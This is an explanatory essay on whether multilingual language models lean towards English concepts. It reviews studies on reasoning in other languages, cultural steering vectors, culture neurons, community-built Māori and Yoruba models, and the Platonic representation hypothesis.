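The average Distinct Score for the 14 languages other than English was 5.3 to 7.7 points higher than for English, depending on the model, or about one more distinct answer in every 15. Mixing the languages usually did better than the average single language, and sometimes better than the best one. The advantage of mixing grew with the number of answers sampled, up to 200 per question.

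The researchers also averaged the latents over each model's reasoning and measured each language's distance from English. Languages further from English produced more varied answers, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. This could mean that different languages lead a model to organise ideas differently, the Whorfian hypothesis behind the study. But latents also carry information about spelling and grammar, so those from Hebrew text will differ from those from English text even if the ideas are the same.

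The ranking of the languages also fits the Whorfian explanation poorly. Norwegian is closely related to English, and its speakers live in a fairly similar society, yet reasoning in Norwegian made the answers much more varied. Reasoning in Chinese made hardly any difference in Qwen3-8B. A more mundane explanation is that Qwen's developers trained it most thoroughly in Chinese and English, so its answers vary less in those two languages than in others. But this doesn't easily account for DeepSeek-14B, whose answers became no more varied when it reasoned in Malay.

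Some of the extra variety may come from worse answers. On average, reasoning in other languages lowered answer quality by only 1 to 2.2 points out of 100, as graded by GPT-4o mini. But in DeepSeek-14B, reasoning in Hebrew lowered the score from 95.8 to 89.2.

The researchers also tried the method on survey questions about values. They measured variety by the entropy of the answers, scaled from 0 (always the same option) to 100. Reasoning in 15 languages raised Qwen3-8B's score from 40 to 59, while asking it in English to give novel answers raised it to 53. In the larger Qwen3-32B, asking for novelty scored higher than mixing languages, 53 to 50.

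A high score here shows only that the answers are spread out, and a model that answered at random would score 100. The study did not check whether reasoning in Hebrew or Norwegian produced values that speakers of those languages hold. A high score therefore doesn't show what people in Norway think, though that may not matter to someone who only wants a wider range of suggestions from an assistant.

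### What leaving English costs in accuracy

Variety doesn't help on questions with a right answer, and models often do better in English, as Qwen-3-32B did when Tamo and colleagues gave it instructions in English. In *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, Mitra and Agrawal (2026) examined how much of the lower accuracy in other languages comes from reading the question. They gave two small models multiple-choice questions in the original language, in English, or in both together. One test asks about a short passage, and the other is an exam with ten options per question. The table shows the percentage of right answers for Urdu and Yoruba, the two languages with the least training text.

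| Test | Model | Original language | English | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading passage | Qwen3-4B | 46 | 85 | 82 |
| Reading passage | Llama-3.1-8B | 45 | 44 | 44 |
| Exam | Qwen3-4B | 29 | 36 | 45 |
| Exam | Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 29 | 34 |

Qwen3-4B answered most of the reading questions correctly once they were in English, so its main difficulty was understanding Urdu and Yoruba. Llama got 82 percent right when English replaced languages with plenty of text, but 44 percent when it replaced Urdu and Yoruba. This gap is odd because the test asks the same questions in every language, so the English versions should be about equally easy whichever language they replace. Something in the set-up may have interfered, so the Llama figures deserve less weight.

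On the exam, both models scored highest when given the two languages together, but their confidence matched their accuracy less closely than when they were given only the original language. For Qwen3-4B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 13 to 18 points.

The models in these tests chose an option without writing out any reasoning, so the results measure how much worse models do when they read questions in another language, not when they reason in it. The two effects may be very different. A model that misunderstands a Yoruba question will carry that misunderstanding into its reasoning in any language, but if it reads Yoruba well, it might do nearly as well reasoning in Yoruba as in another language.

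English isn't always the best choice, either. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports tests on puzzles that people tend to get wrong, including questions about word frequency and the Wason selection task, in which one chooses which cards to turn over to check a rule.

| Assistant | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 48% | 81% | 77% |
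| Claude | 61% | 89% | 81% |
| Gemini | 76% | 99% | 67% |

All three assistants did much better in Hebrew than in English. This doesn't necessarily mean they reason better in Hebrew, because word frequencies vary by language and the questions may not have been equally hard. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model always does best in its dominant language.

The reading test suggests that someone who writes in Yoruba would probably benefit from translating a passage about office communication into English first. But translating everything would lose some information. Once Māori *tungāne* has been translated as "brother", the model can't recover the information about the speaker's sex that the original word carried, however well it reasons in English.

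## Can a model be steered towards a culture?

Anyone who wants a model to answer more like people in Lagos or Rotorua can rewrite the prompt, retrain the model, or alter its latents while it generates text. Like the logit lens, the last method requires access to the model's parameters.

### How a steering vector works

Researchers usually start with two sets of texts that differ in one respect. One set might be questions that begin with "I live in Turkey", and the other the same questions without that sentence. They run the model on both sets, record the latent at the end of each text at a chosen layer, and subtract one average from the other:

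$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i^{-})$$

Here the $x_i^{+}$ are the texts with the sentence and the $x_i^{-}$ are those without it. Most of what the two sets have in common cancels out, which leaves a direction that stands roughly for living in Turkey. While the model writes, the researchers add a multiple of this vector to its latents at that layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma v$$

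The number $\gamma$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model the other way.

Suppose latents have only three numbers, and the averages for the two sets are (3, 1, 4) and (2, 2, 1). Then $v$ is (1, −1, 3). The model is about to name a character in a story, and its latent is (1, 2, 0). In the unembedding, the row for "George" is (1, 1, 0) and the row for the Turkish name "Emre" is (0, 0, 1).

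| Strength $\gamma$ | Latent after steering | Score for "George" | Score for "Emre" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | (3, 0, 6) | 3 | 6 |

At a strength of 2, the character becomes Emre. In a real model, many more layers process the altered latent before it outputs a word, so the effect is harder to predict. If $\gamma$ is too large, the latent is unlike any that occurred in training, and the output turns into repetition or nonsense. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also mentions earlier work in which the same vector helped on some inputs but failed or even had the opposite effect on others.

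### Steering by topic

Schut and colleagues tested whether vectors made from one language work in another. They chose 72 target words, such as "animal", "good" and "thermodynamics", and wrote ten sentences and ten prompts for each in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. They made each vector from the sentences by subtracting the latents for the word's opposite ("good" minus "bad") or, if it had no natural opposite, those for a general set of sentences. The prompts were openings that the target word could complete but didn't have to, such as "They adopted a", which might continue with "animal" or "daughter".

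The researchers added one vector to steer the model towards a topic and another to keep it writing in the desired language. An attempt counted as a success if the sentence contained the target word and wasn't repetitive or incoherent. Vectors made from English sentences generally worked best, even better than those made from sentences in the language the model was writing in.

This can't be because some languages are easier to steer than others, since the comparison is between different vectors applied to the same Dutch or French prompts. But the vectors made from English may be less noisy. The sentences also weren't perfectly matched. One of the Dutch sentences for "animal" contains *huisdier* ("pet"), so the Dutch vector may have pointed partly towards pets. An English vector could also be longer, which has the same effect as a larger $\gamma$.

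The advantage of English may also be small. Schut and colleagues say that Wu and colleagues, in similar experiments, found English vectors only as good as those from the output language or slightly better. The vectors for the same topic were fairly similar across languages, particularly in the early middle layers. Each vector seems to combine a topic shared across languages with something specific to one language, much as Dumas and colleagues' averaging experiments suggested.

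None of this is about culture, since Dutch and English speakers agree closely on what an animal is. An English vector for "brother" might well make a model write about brothers in Māori, but the model would still have to choose between *tuakana*, *teina* and *tungāne*. A test for the topic wouldn't show whether it chose correctly.

### Vectors for countries

Most Japanese pumpkins are green. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, but "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. The model had the information but used it only when the prompt named the country.

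They measured this gap with questions that have one American answer and one local answer, such as which of two names is more common "here". The questions covered names, cities and everyday customs, in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Adding "I live in Turkey", or the equivalent, raised the share of local answers by more than 10 percentage points in most of the seven models, and by 68 points for Aya-8B in Bengali. Even one local word in the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed much of the gap.

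Veselovsky and colleagues then tried to get the same effect in Gemma-2-9B with a vector. They computed it by subtracting the latents for prompts that didn't name the country from the latents for prompts that did, once using English prompts and once using prompts in the local language. The table shows the share of local answers. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Country | No country named | Vector from English prompts | Vector from local-language prompts | Country named in the prompt |
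|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62% | 66% | 78% | 88% |
| France | 60% | 64% | 67% | 90% |
| Russia | 55% | 78% | 74% | 86% |
| Turkey | 56% | 70% | 70% | 91% |

Steering helped for every country, but never as much as naming the country. The English vector did slightly better than the vector from local prompts for Russia, about as well for Turkey, and much worse for Bangladesh. So the advantage that Schut and colleagues found for English doesn't extend consistently to culture. Bengali, where the English vector did worst, is also the language in this group most like Yoruba in having little text for its number of speakers.

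A vector averaged from the other countries also helped a little. It might only have steered the model away from American answers, since one of the two answers was always American. But the researchers found a similar improvement when each of several answers came from a different country.

The vectors did better on open-ended writing. Veselovsky and colleagues had the model write 30 stories from each of 24 prompts and measured how similar the stories were to one another. For Turkish, the average similarity was 0.40 with no country named, 0.43 with the country in the prompt and 0.41 with steering. A language model also rated the steered stories as less stereotyped and more faithful to the culture than those from prompts that named the country. The researchers list as a limitation that no one from the cultures in question judged the stories.

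The question of which name is common in Turkey has a factual answer, whereas the colour of a pumpkin or a wedding dress is a default guess. If a model answers "green" after steering, its assumption about where the conversation is taking place has changed, but its concept of a pumpkin can stay the same.

### Building a culture from features

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) built their vectors from features. They gathered 4,334 short statements about 22 countries, half from a collection of web text and half written by GPT-4.1. They looked for the features whose activity best predicted which country a statement was about. For each country, they averaged the activity of those features over its statements and subtracted the average for the other countries. They converted the difference back into a vector and added it to the latents.

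Two language models compared stories Gemma-2-9B wrote with this vector against stories from prompts with statements such as "I am from Thailand". Both picked the steered story as more faithful to the culture in 48 percent of comparisons and the prompted story in 24 percent. The rest were ties or disagreements. They judged the cultural details rarer in the steered story in 53 percent of comparisons and in the prompted story in 17 percent. Combining the two methods worked even better.

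Steering alone won 19 of 25 comparisons for Thailand but only 5 for Egypt, where it lost 11. Steering did help for Egypt when the prompt also named the country. The researchers suspect that the Egyptian vector carries relevant knowledge but doesn't identify the country well enough by itself.

These figures probably overstate somewhat how well steering works. For each country, Khanuja and colleagues chose the lowest strength at which the steered stories scored higher than those from prompts naming the country. This biases the comparison in favour of steering if they used the same stories to choose the strength and to make the comparison. They also report that steering made the model's output less American and British, but they measured this with the same features they had used for steering.

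Other researchers have tried to steer values. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) made steering vectors to compare with its own method. It contrasted instructions to answer as someone from a country who holds a typical value with instructions to answer as someone who holds the opposite value. The paper attributes the vectors' results to a poor match between one fixed direction and a target with six attributes. People in a country may be more religious than Americans and also more tolerant of divorce, but a single vector for that country can't be adjusted for each question.

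*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) builds steering vectors without using country names. It pairs one dilemma with two possible responses, one from each end of a scale of values, and uses the difference between their latents as the vector. This should keep food and place names out of the vector, though someone still has to decide which scales describe a culture. *YaPO* (2026) trains its vectors instead of averaging, and covers 15 cultural contexts, including some that share a language. It reports closing the gap that Veselovsky and colleagues found between prompts that name a country and prompts that don't.

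### Who decides whether it worked?

Questions with a known answer are easy to mark, but most of the claims about stories and values rest on judgments by another language model. Such judges differ a lot. In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026), 47.6 percent of GPT-4o's answers counted as free of cultural bias when language models judged them separately, and 69 percent when several models voted. The same method produced the answers both times, so changing how they were judged made a bigger difference than many of the improvements reported in steering studies.

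A judge may also react to surface details. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) examined stories that models wrote in English, French and Chinese, and found that translating cultural details and hiding names made it much harder to tell which language a story came from. A steered story whose characters have Thai names and eat Thai food could therefore score well for faithfulness even if they behave like Americans, which Thai readers would be more likely to notice than the judge.

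### Neurons for culture

If a model represents culture in particular neurons, researchers could adjust those neurons directly. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for such neurons in four models, using texts associated with English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. The texts included proverbs, poems, survey answers and examples of politeness. They measured how evenly each neuron's activity was spread across the six cultures and kept the 1 percent with the least even spread. They then removed any neurons that were specific to a language, which they had identified in the same way using Wikipedia articles.

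On average, 56.7 percent of the culture neurons remained. Switching these off in Llama-3.1-8B made the model worse at predicting text from the matching culture and hardly affected its performance on text from other cultures. The loss in performance was about three quarters of that from switching off all the culture neurons.

This shows that the neurons matter for those texts, but it's less clear that they represent culture. The survey statements for German, for example, are in German, like *Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben* ("family is important in my life"). A neuron that responds to conversational or poetic German would be inactive on German Wikipedia and active on such texts, so it would be mistaken for a neuron for German culture. Switching neurons off also doesn't show that turning them up would make an answer more German.

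*Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) found some neurons that matter for cultural questions in general and others tied to single cultures, mostly in the early to middle layers. Namazifard and Galke found no neurons common to all six cultures, and the neurons they did find were mostly in the upper layers. The two studies may have identified different kinds of neurons, since the first started from questions about cultural knowledge and the second from the texts that activate each neuron.

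### Subtracting English

If models lean towards English, one option is to remove the English part of their latents. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Multilingual Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs and LVLMs via Representation Engineering*, tried both removing and adding it. To estimate that part, they had models solve 100 problems in English and in another language, and averaged the difference between the latents at the end of the two solutions.

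Their main method adds this English vector in the middle layers. Adding it alone made Qwen2.5-7B switch languages, and the share of answers in the right language fell from 85 to 26 percent. Adding a second vector a few layers later returned the output to the original language and raised the share to 93 percent. In a separate experiment, they subtracted the English vector in the early layers, where the model is still processing the question's meaning. The table shows the percentage of school mathematics problems the model got right.

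| Language | No steering | English added, then output language restored | English subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 78.4 | 81.6 | 83.2 |
| Japanese | 65.2 | 71.2 | 68.8 |
| French | 77.2 | 79.2 | 77.2 |
| Thai | 71.6 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| Swahili | 12.4 | 17.2 | 19.2 |

Subtracting English helped in most languages but made no difference in French or Spanish. In a related model that also takes images, the same subtraction lowered scores in every language. Li and colleagues suggest that this model learned to connect images with words mostly through English, so removing English damaged the connection.

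Mathematics has the same answers everywhere, so these scores don't measure anything about culture. Subtracting the vector would also fail to remove an English concept that the model uses in both languages. If a model relied on the English concept of a brother in both its English and its Swahili runs, that concept would be in both averages and would cancel out. The vector would contain only what differs between the runs, such as vocabulary and grammar.

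Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, did test the effect on local knowledge. They asked Gemma 3 12B multiple-choice questions in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. Some had the same answer everywhere. For others, such as "What is the emergency number?", the answer depended on the country, which the model had to guess from the language.

One study first trained copies of the model with methods meant to bring its languages closer together. All the methods improved answers to general questions but worsened answers to local ones. The most harmful method lowered the local score by 3.4 percentage points and raised the general score by 1.9. In the most mildly trained copy, adding an English vector in a middle layer lowered the local score from 46.9 to 46.5 percent, while a vector made from questions with and without a named country raised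 it to 48.1 percent.

The English vector worked best at layer 20 of 48 and the local one at layer 28. Veselovsky and colleagues likewise found that local answers formed between layers 23 and 30 of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers. Developers may therefore be able to use the shared middle layers for general knowledge and adjust for the country in slightly later ones. Han and colleagues did this with both vectors at once and improved both scores, but the copies they had trained most aggressively did not fully recover their local knowledge.

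### What would go into a Māori or Yoruba vector?

Khanuja and colleagues' study left out any country with fewer than 500 statements in the original collection, and the 22 countries it covers don't include New Zealand, Nigeria or Peru. Someone who wanted a vector for a Māori or Yoruba outlook would have to find texts for it, most obviously in English.

English descriptions are plentiful, and models process them well, but they often give an outsider's account. One of the features Khanuja and colleagues found most distinctive of Russia concerns sanctions and geopolitics, which is how Russia appears in English-language news but probably not how most Russians would describe their culture. The problem could be worse for Yoruba. Many English texts about how Yoruba speakers distinguish knowing from believing draw on Hallen and Sodipo, whose account of *mọ̀* other philosophers dispute. A vector made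 from those texts and labelled "Yoruba" would push the model towards one side of that dispute.

Texts by Māori or Yoruba speakers would avoid this, but there are few of them. Scarcity matters less for the averaging than one might expect. If a single text's latent typically differs from its set's average by $\sigma$ in some direction, the random error in a vector made from two independent sets of $n$ texts is about

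$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With 100 texts in each set, that is $0.14\sigma$, and with 10,000 it is $0.014\sigma$. Han and colleagues made their vectors from only 100 examples. Even the 17 million words of Ayacucho Quechua on the web would make more than 80,000 texts of 200 words.

Adding more texts doesn't remove a bias they share, though. Much of the web text in small languages is scripture, so a vector that contrasts Quechua web pages with English ones may steer the model towards the Bible. Using translations of the same texts would keep the subject matter the same, but both sets would then express the same outlook, and the vector would represent little except the difference in language. And if the model barely understands Yoruba, its latents for Yoruba texts may not reflect the differences a Yoruba reader would see, however many texts are averaged.

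It might be better for speakers to write pairs of responses to the same situation, in their own language, and decide which one fits their culture. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* uses pairs of this form. A small group could manage a hundred pairs, but they would have to agree on whose outlook the vector represents, since Māori and Yoruba speakers disagree among themselves as much as anyone else.

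Even a well-made vector adds the same push whether the speaker in a story is a man or a woman, while the choice between *tuakana* and *tungāne* depends on the speaker's sex. A vector might make a model more likely to use a distinction it has already learned, but it's hard to see how it could add one the model never learned.

### Prompts and retraining

Naming the culture in the prompt is the easiest alternative, and on questions with a definite answer it beat steering in every country that Veselovsky and colleagues tested. It works on any assistant. A prompt can also explain a rule that a vector can't easily convey, such as that only a woman calls her brother *tungāne*. However, prompting makes the writing more uniform and stereotyped, as with the clay-pot metaphors for death in India.

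Writing the prompt in another language is a weaker signal. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* found that Chinese prompts introduced an East Asian bias without removing the Western one.

Retraining a model on text from a region changes its parameters, so it can add facts, words and distinctions that the model lacked. Waight and colleagues' experiment with news articles is strong evidence that retraining changes a model's answers, and Takase and Honda's comparison of models suggests the same. Developers have made regional models, such as Sarvam-m for India and the regional versions of Tiny Aya. But no one has tested whether such training changes a model's concepts as well as its facts and opinions.

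The choice of training text matters a great deal. One of the methods that reduced local knowledge in Han and colleagues' model was training on English instructions and answers translated into six other languages with Google Translate. Developers who lack good examples in a language often do the same, which may teach the model to answer in that language as it would in English.

### Models built by language communities

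The Nigerian government announced N-ATLAS, a model for Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and English, in September 2025. According to *N-ATLaS-LLM*, the company Awarri's description of the model, it is Meta's Llama-3 8B with further training. Techsoma, a technology news site, reports that this training used nearly 400 million tokens in about 918,000 examples, 318,000 in English and 200,000 in each of the other languages. Thousands of Nigerians also recorded speech for the project, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria wants an AI that speaks like its people* (2025).

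Techsoma writes that N-ATLAS explains cultural concepts in Yoruba with nuance, but cites no test of this. The model starts from Llama-3, whose middle layers lean towards English, and English is still the largest part of its additional training. N-ATLAS may well write better Yoruba than Llama-3. Because it is open, researchers could compare the two models' latents to see whether the Nigerian training also changed how the middle layers represent Yoruba words.

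Researchers at the University of Waikato in New Zealand tried something similar on a much smaller scale. In *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, they describe training older open models on Māori text, mostly with consumer graphics cards, so that the data could stay on campus. They found that the Māori part of one large web collection was low quality and often not in Māori. A native speaker told them that machine translations of English examples were also poor.

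After training partly on such translations, a Llama-2 model got a request in Māori about the Kīngitanga, the Māori King movement. It replied with a Māori sentence about the glory displayed by the "King's Crown", a phrase it wrote in English. This looks like an English idea of kingship in Māori words, though a small model with so little training could also have produced it by chance. Other answers broke down into a single repeated word.

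Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to five *iwi* (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand, has concentrated on speech. According to *Gramsci's Nightmare* (2025), its transcription model is 92 percent accurate, but its collection of recordings is probably too small for a large language model. Te Hiku's Papa Reo project aims to build tools that work with smaller datasets, according to the IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*. These tools don't change how ChatGPT or Claude represents Māori, and a transcription model doesn't need a concept of a *tuakana* to transcribe the word.

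Community control affects which form of Māori a model learns. ChatGPT writes the standardised form taught in schools and used on national television, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values* (2026). Te Hiku Media's terms for one set of recordings, published by RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, forbid any reuse the parties have not agreed to. They also require a review of how well the transcription tools handle dialect and names no longer in use.

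## Could one shared space hold more than one way of dividing up the world?

Critics of English-leaning models often fear that the concepts of smaller languages will disappear, which would be worse than clumsy writing in a language like Yoruba. The argument for this has four steps.

1. When a model reads text in another language, the latents in its middle layers lie closer to English words than to words of that language.
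2. The middle layers are where the model works out what the text means.
3. So the model works out the meaning with English concepts.
4. So other languages' concepts drop out of what the model writes and, as more people rely on such models, out of use.

The claim about closeness to English holds for Llama-2 when it translates French into Chinese. It fails for Baichuan-2, whose representations are closer to Chinese, and for mGPT, in which the lens shows no English. To apply the claim to today's assistants, we would have to assume that they process Quechua as Llama-2 processes French.

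The claim about the middle layers is roughly right. But Gemma forms country-dependent answers in somewhat later layers, so the argument also holds only if no later layer restores a distinction missing from the middle layers.

The conclusion about English concepts needs the most additional support. It follows only if a latent closest to an English word has that word's meaning and no more. The last step of the argument assumes that people pick up the concepts of the assistants they use. A Māori family will presumably go on saying *tuakana* at home whatever ChatGPT writes. A learner who has no fluent relatives and practises with an assistant is at greater risk of picking up its concepts.

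### Room for both sets of distinctions

A single space can hold two ways of classifying the same things. Suppose a latent has three numbers for a speaker and their sibling. The first is 1 if the speaker is a man and −1 if she is a woman, the second is 1 if the sibling is male and −1 if female, and the third is 1 if the sibling is older than the speaker and −1 if younger.

| Sibling | Latent | English | Māori |
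|---|---|---|---|
| A man's elder brother | (1, 1, 1) | brother | *tuakana* |
| A woman's elder sister | (−1, −1, 1) | sister | *tuakana* |
| A woman's elder brother | (−1, 1, 1) | brother | *tungāne* |

The same numbers can support both the English and the Māori classifications without interference. Later layers can select the English word using only the second number. The Māori word depends on whether the first two numbers match and, if they do, on the third number as well.

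Real latents have room for more than one way of dividing up the world. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{8192}$, or 0.011, so they are within a degree or so of a right angle. A model can therefore store a great many distinctions with little interference. It doesn't need a word for each one, because having a word and having a representation are separate properties, as *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out.

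Philosophers have a more general reason to doubt that closeness settles meaning. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem that Jerry Fodor raised about minds. Suppose a brain state usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but a horse in poor light also triggers it. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "dog or horse in poor light", and the person can never mistake a horse for a dog. One popular solution is that a state's meaning depends on how the rest of the system uses it. On this view, a latent closest to "brother" means "brother" only if later layers use it that way. If they use it to infer that the speaker is a woman, it means something nearer to *tungāne*.

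This reply also weakens the case for shared concepts, because latents from two languages can lie close together while later layers use them differently.

### What bilingual people share

Evidence from bilingual people suggests that two languages can share one store of meanings without destroying concepts. Chen (2024), in *Modeling the Structure of the Human Semantic System*, scanned the brains of people fluent in English and Chinese while they read the same stories in both languages. She modelled how each small region of the brain responded to word meanings in each language, then compared the two models. The two languages largely shared the same representations, but the language being read shifted them in small, systematic ways that changed how the brain represented whole categories of concepts.

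*Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations* (Yan, Chavez and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in recordings of single brain cells. The cells were in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, of four people who had spoken English and Spanish since early childhood. A few cells responded alike to pairs such as "earth" and *tierra*. Most responded to different meanings in the two languages, but the distances between words across the whole group of cells were much the same in both. The researchers could predict the response to a Spanish word they had left out by rotating the English data.

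The rotation that Zhou and colleagues found between an English and a German model works in a similar way. Patching a rotated latent into the German model made the source prompt's answer more likely in 85 percent of cases, compared with 98 percent for a latent from the German model itself and about 50 percent for random noise.

The brain-cell study is small, and Dolan (2026) notes in *Bilingual brains use a shared neural map to translate meaning across languages* that one patient was under general anaesthetic and had already lost part of the temporal lobe. English and Spanish also have much in common. Still, both brain studies suggest that a person's languages can share most of a store of meanings and keep some differences.

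*Are Translation Equivalents Always Activated When Bilinguals Perform a Task* describes the revised hierarchical model, according to which a beginner reaches the meaning of a foreign word through its first-language equivalent, while a fluent speaker reaches it directly. An English-speaking beginner who reads *fleuve* would think of "river" and miss that a *fleuve* flows into the sea. A language model might similarly treat French like a fluent speaker and Quechua like a beginner. The strong claim that it translates through English words could then be true for languages researchers haven't tested, even if it is false for the ones they have.

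Others doubt that the two languages share their concepts completely, because the words in a translation pair may differ in meaning. *The Mental Lexicon Features of the Hakka-Mandarin Dialect Bilingual* describes an alternative, the sense model, in which the two words share some senses, while other senses belong to only one of them. The Māori sibling terms fit this model better than they fit a single shared concept of "brother".

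The comparison with people has an obvious weakness. A model learns the word *tuakana* only from text, while a Māori speaker learns it by having or being one, with relatives there to correct mistakes.

### What a model may never learn

A model learns distinctions that help it predict the next token. Suppose *tungāne* appears once in every 50,000 words. The public web collection with 86.8 million words of Māori would then contain about 1,700 examples. If one in 20 comes with a clue to the speaker's sex, the model has fewer than 90 chances to learn how the word differs from "brother". A model that ignored the difference would predict almost as well.

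Weak alignment with English also doesn't show that a language has kept its own concepts. A Quechua latent may lie far from its English counterpart because the model has learned Quechua badly. Zhou and colleagues found that models of different languages became more alike as training text increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, and *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) cites earlier findings that similarity across languages is weaker for low-resource languages.

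What the model does learn may come from outsiders. A glossary that translates *tuakana* as "elder brother" gives the wrong rule, and there is probably more English text about Māori life than text in Māori. The best reply is that one good definition can replace many examples. A model trained on Te Ara's English chart of family terms has the information it needs to classify siblings correctly. But definitions leave out a good deal, such as the expectation that a *tuakana* will guide a *teina*, and a model can repeat a definition without ever applying it.

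### Do good models converge on one picture of reality?

The language of the training text may matter less than all this suggests, because every language describes the same world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They give three reasons. The more tasks a model must handle, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Larger models are more likely to find the best one. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

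They also offer a proof for an idealised world. Some training methods learn vectors whose similarity reflects how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict:

$$f(x_a) \cdot f(x_b) \approx \log \frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)} + c$$

Here $f(x)$ is the vector for an observation $x$, such as a word or an image, and $c$ is a constant. If umbrellas are five times as common near rain as they are overall, the fraction is 5. Suppose every event has exactly one description in each medium, and every description fits exactly one event. Text and photographs then have the same pattern of co-occurrence, so models trained on either will learn the same similarities.

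Languages violate this assumption wherever their concepts differ. Māori speakers use different words for people whom English speakers would all call "my brother". Huh and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and suggest that two representations can align only to the extent that their sources share information. We can calculate this limit for siblings. If all eight combinations of speaker's sex, sibling's sex and relative age are equally likely, "brother" or "sister" carries one bit of information and the Māori term carries two. But *tuakana* and *teina* don't specify the sibling's sex, so the English and Māori terms share only half a bit.

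The evidence for convergence is also weaker than the name suggests. Huh and colleagues used captioned pictures to measure how many of an item's nearest neighbours were the same in a language model and a vision model. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the highest score was about 0.16 out of 1. If each item has ten neighbours, that is between one and two in common. Chance would give about 0.01 with 1,024 items, so the overlap is real but modest.

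Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that bigger models score higher on many such measures even when they have nothing in common. Longer latent vectors produce more chance similarity, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. When the researchers estimated these effects by shuffling the items and corrected for them, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Models still agreed on which items were neighbours, though not on how far apart they were. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting the best match over all layers can itself remove the overall convergence, so they regard the matter as open.

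Models may also agree only roughly on which items are neighbours. When *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the number of items from 1,024 to millions, text and image models agreed less on an item's few closest neighbours. Agreement stayed stable only when the number of neighbours compared grew in proportion to the collection. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) finds that language models converge in how they represent their inputs but not in how they reason from them.

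Two words can have similar neighbours in a shared space and still express different concepts. "Brother" and *tungāne* can both have "sister", "cousin" and "mother" as neighbours, whether or not the model takes the speaker's sex into account. In *Double Trouble*, adding a second language moved English concepts along scales such as individual versus collective but hardly changed which 25 concepts were nearest to each one.

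In its most favorable form, the convergence thesis implies that models would preserve conceptual diversity. A speaker's sex is a fact about the world, so a model that captured everything the world's texts record would keep it, along with every other distinction people have found worth making. It is harder to say what such a model would do when people disagree about what the world contains.

### Preferences and what exists

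The Whanganui River, in New Zealand's North Island, is a legal person under the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*. Gerrard Albert, who led the negotiations for the Whanganui tribes, explained that "we consider the river an ancestor and always have", according to Eco Jurisprudence Monitor.

Suppose a company wants to divert some of a river's water to generate electricity. One councillor cares most about cheap power and another about trout fishing. They have different preferences, but both see the river as a body of water with various uses. Someone for whom the river is an ancestor might vote with the angler, but would disagree with him if the company offered to stock a better trout lake elsewhere, because a lake can't replace an ancestor.

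The descendant and the councillors may share the concept of an ancestor and disagree only about whether the river is one. On the definition used so far, the difference is conceptual if the descendant's word for "ancestor" properly covers rivers as well as people, and if other things follow from calling the river an ancestor, such as duties of care and limits on who may speak for it. We could tell which is the case from a pattern of inferences, but not from a single statement of belief.

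Developers who want to include more people's views usually collect preferences. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that this can leave unchanged the categories people have to use to express those preferences. He uses the term "ontological flattening" for turning a contested idea into a fixed category that the people affected can't challenge. In one project he discusses, participants proposed 634 concepts for judging public spaces. Workshops reduced these to six criteria, and the training method then turned people's judgments into choices between two images.

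Mushkani doesn't object to simplification if developers record the disagreements and let people revise the categories. If developers asked Whanganui Māori to rate answers for "environmental protection", they could add those preferences to a model, but they would still be treating the Whanganui River, which the Māori regard as an ancestor, as part of the environment.

### Reasoning from kinship or repeating it

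A model could answer a question about the diversion in two ways. It could mention that Māori regard the river as an ancestor, recommend consulting them, and then weigh the electricity against the fish. Or it could start from what descendants owe an ancestor, ask who may speak for the river, treat the loss of a tributary as an injury to the whole river, and look for a way to repair the relationship.

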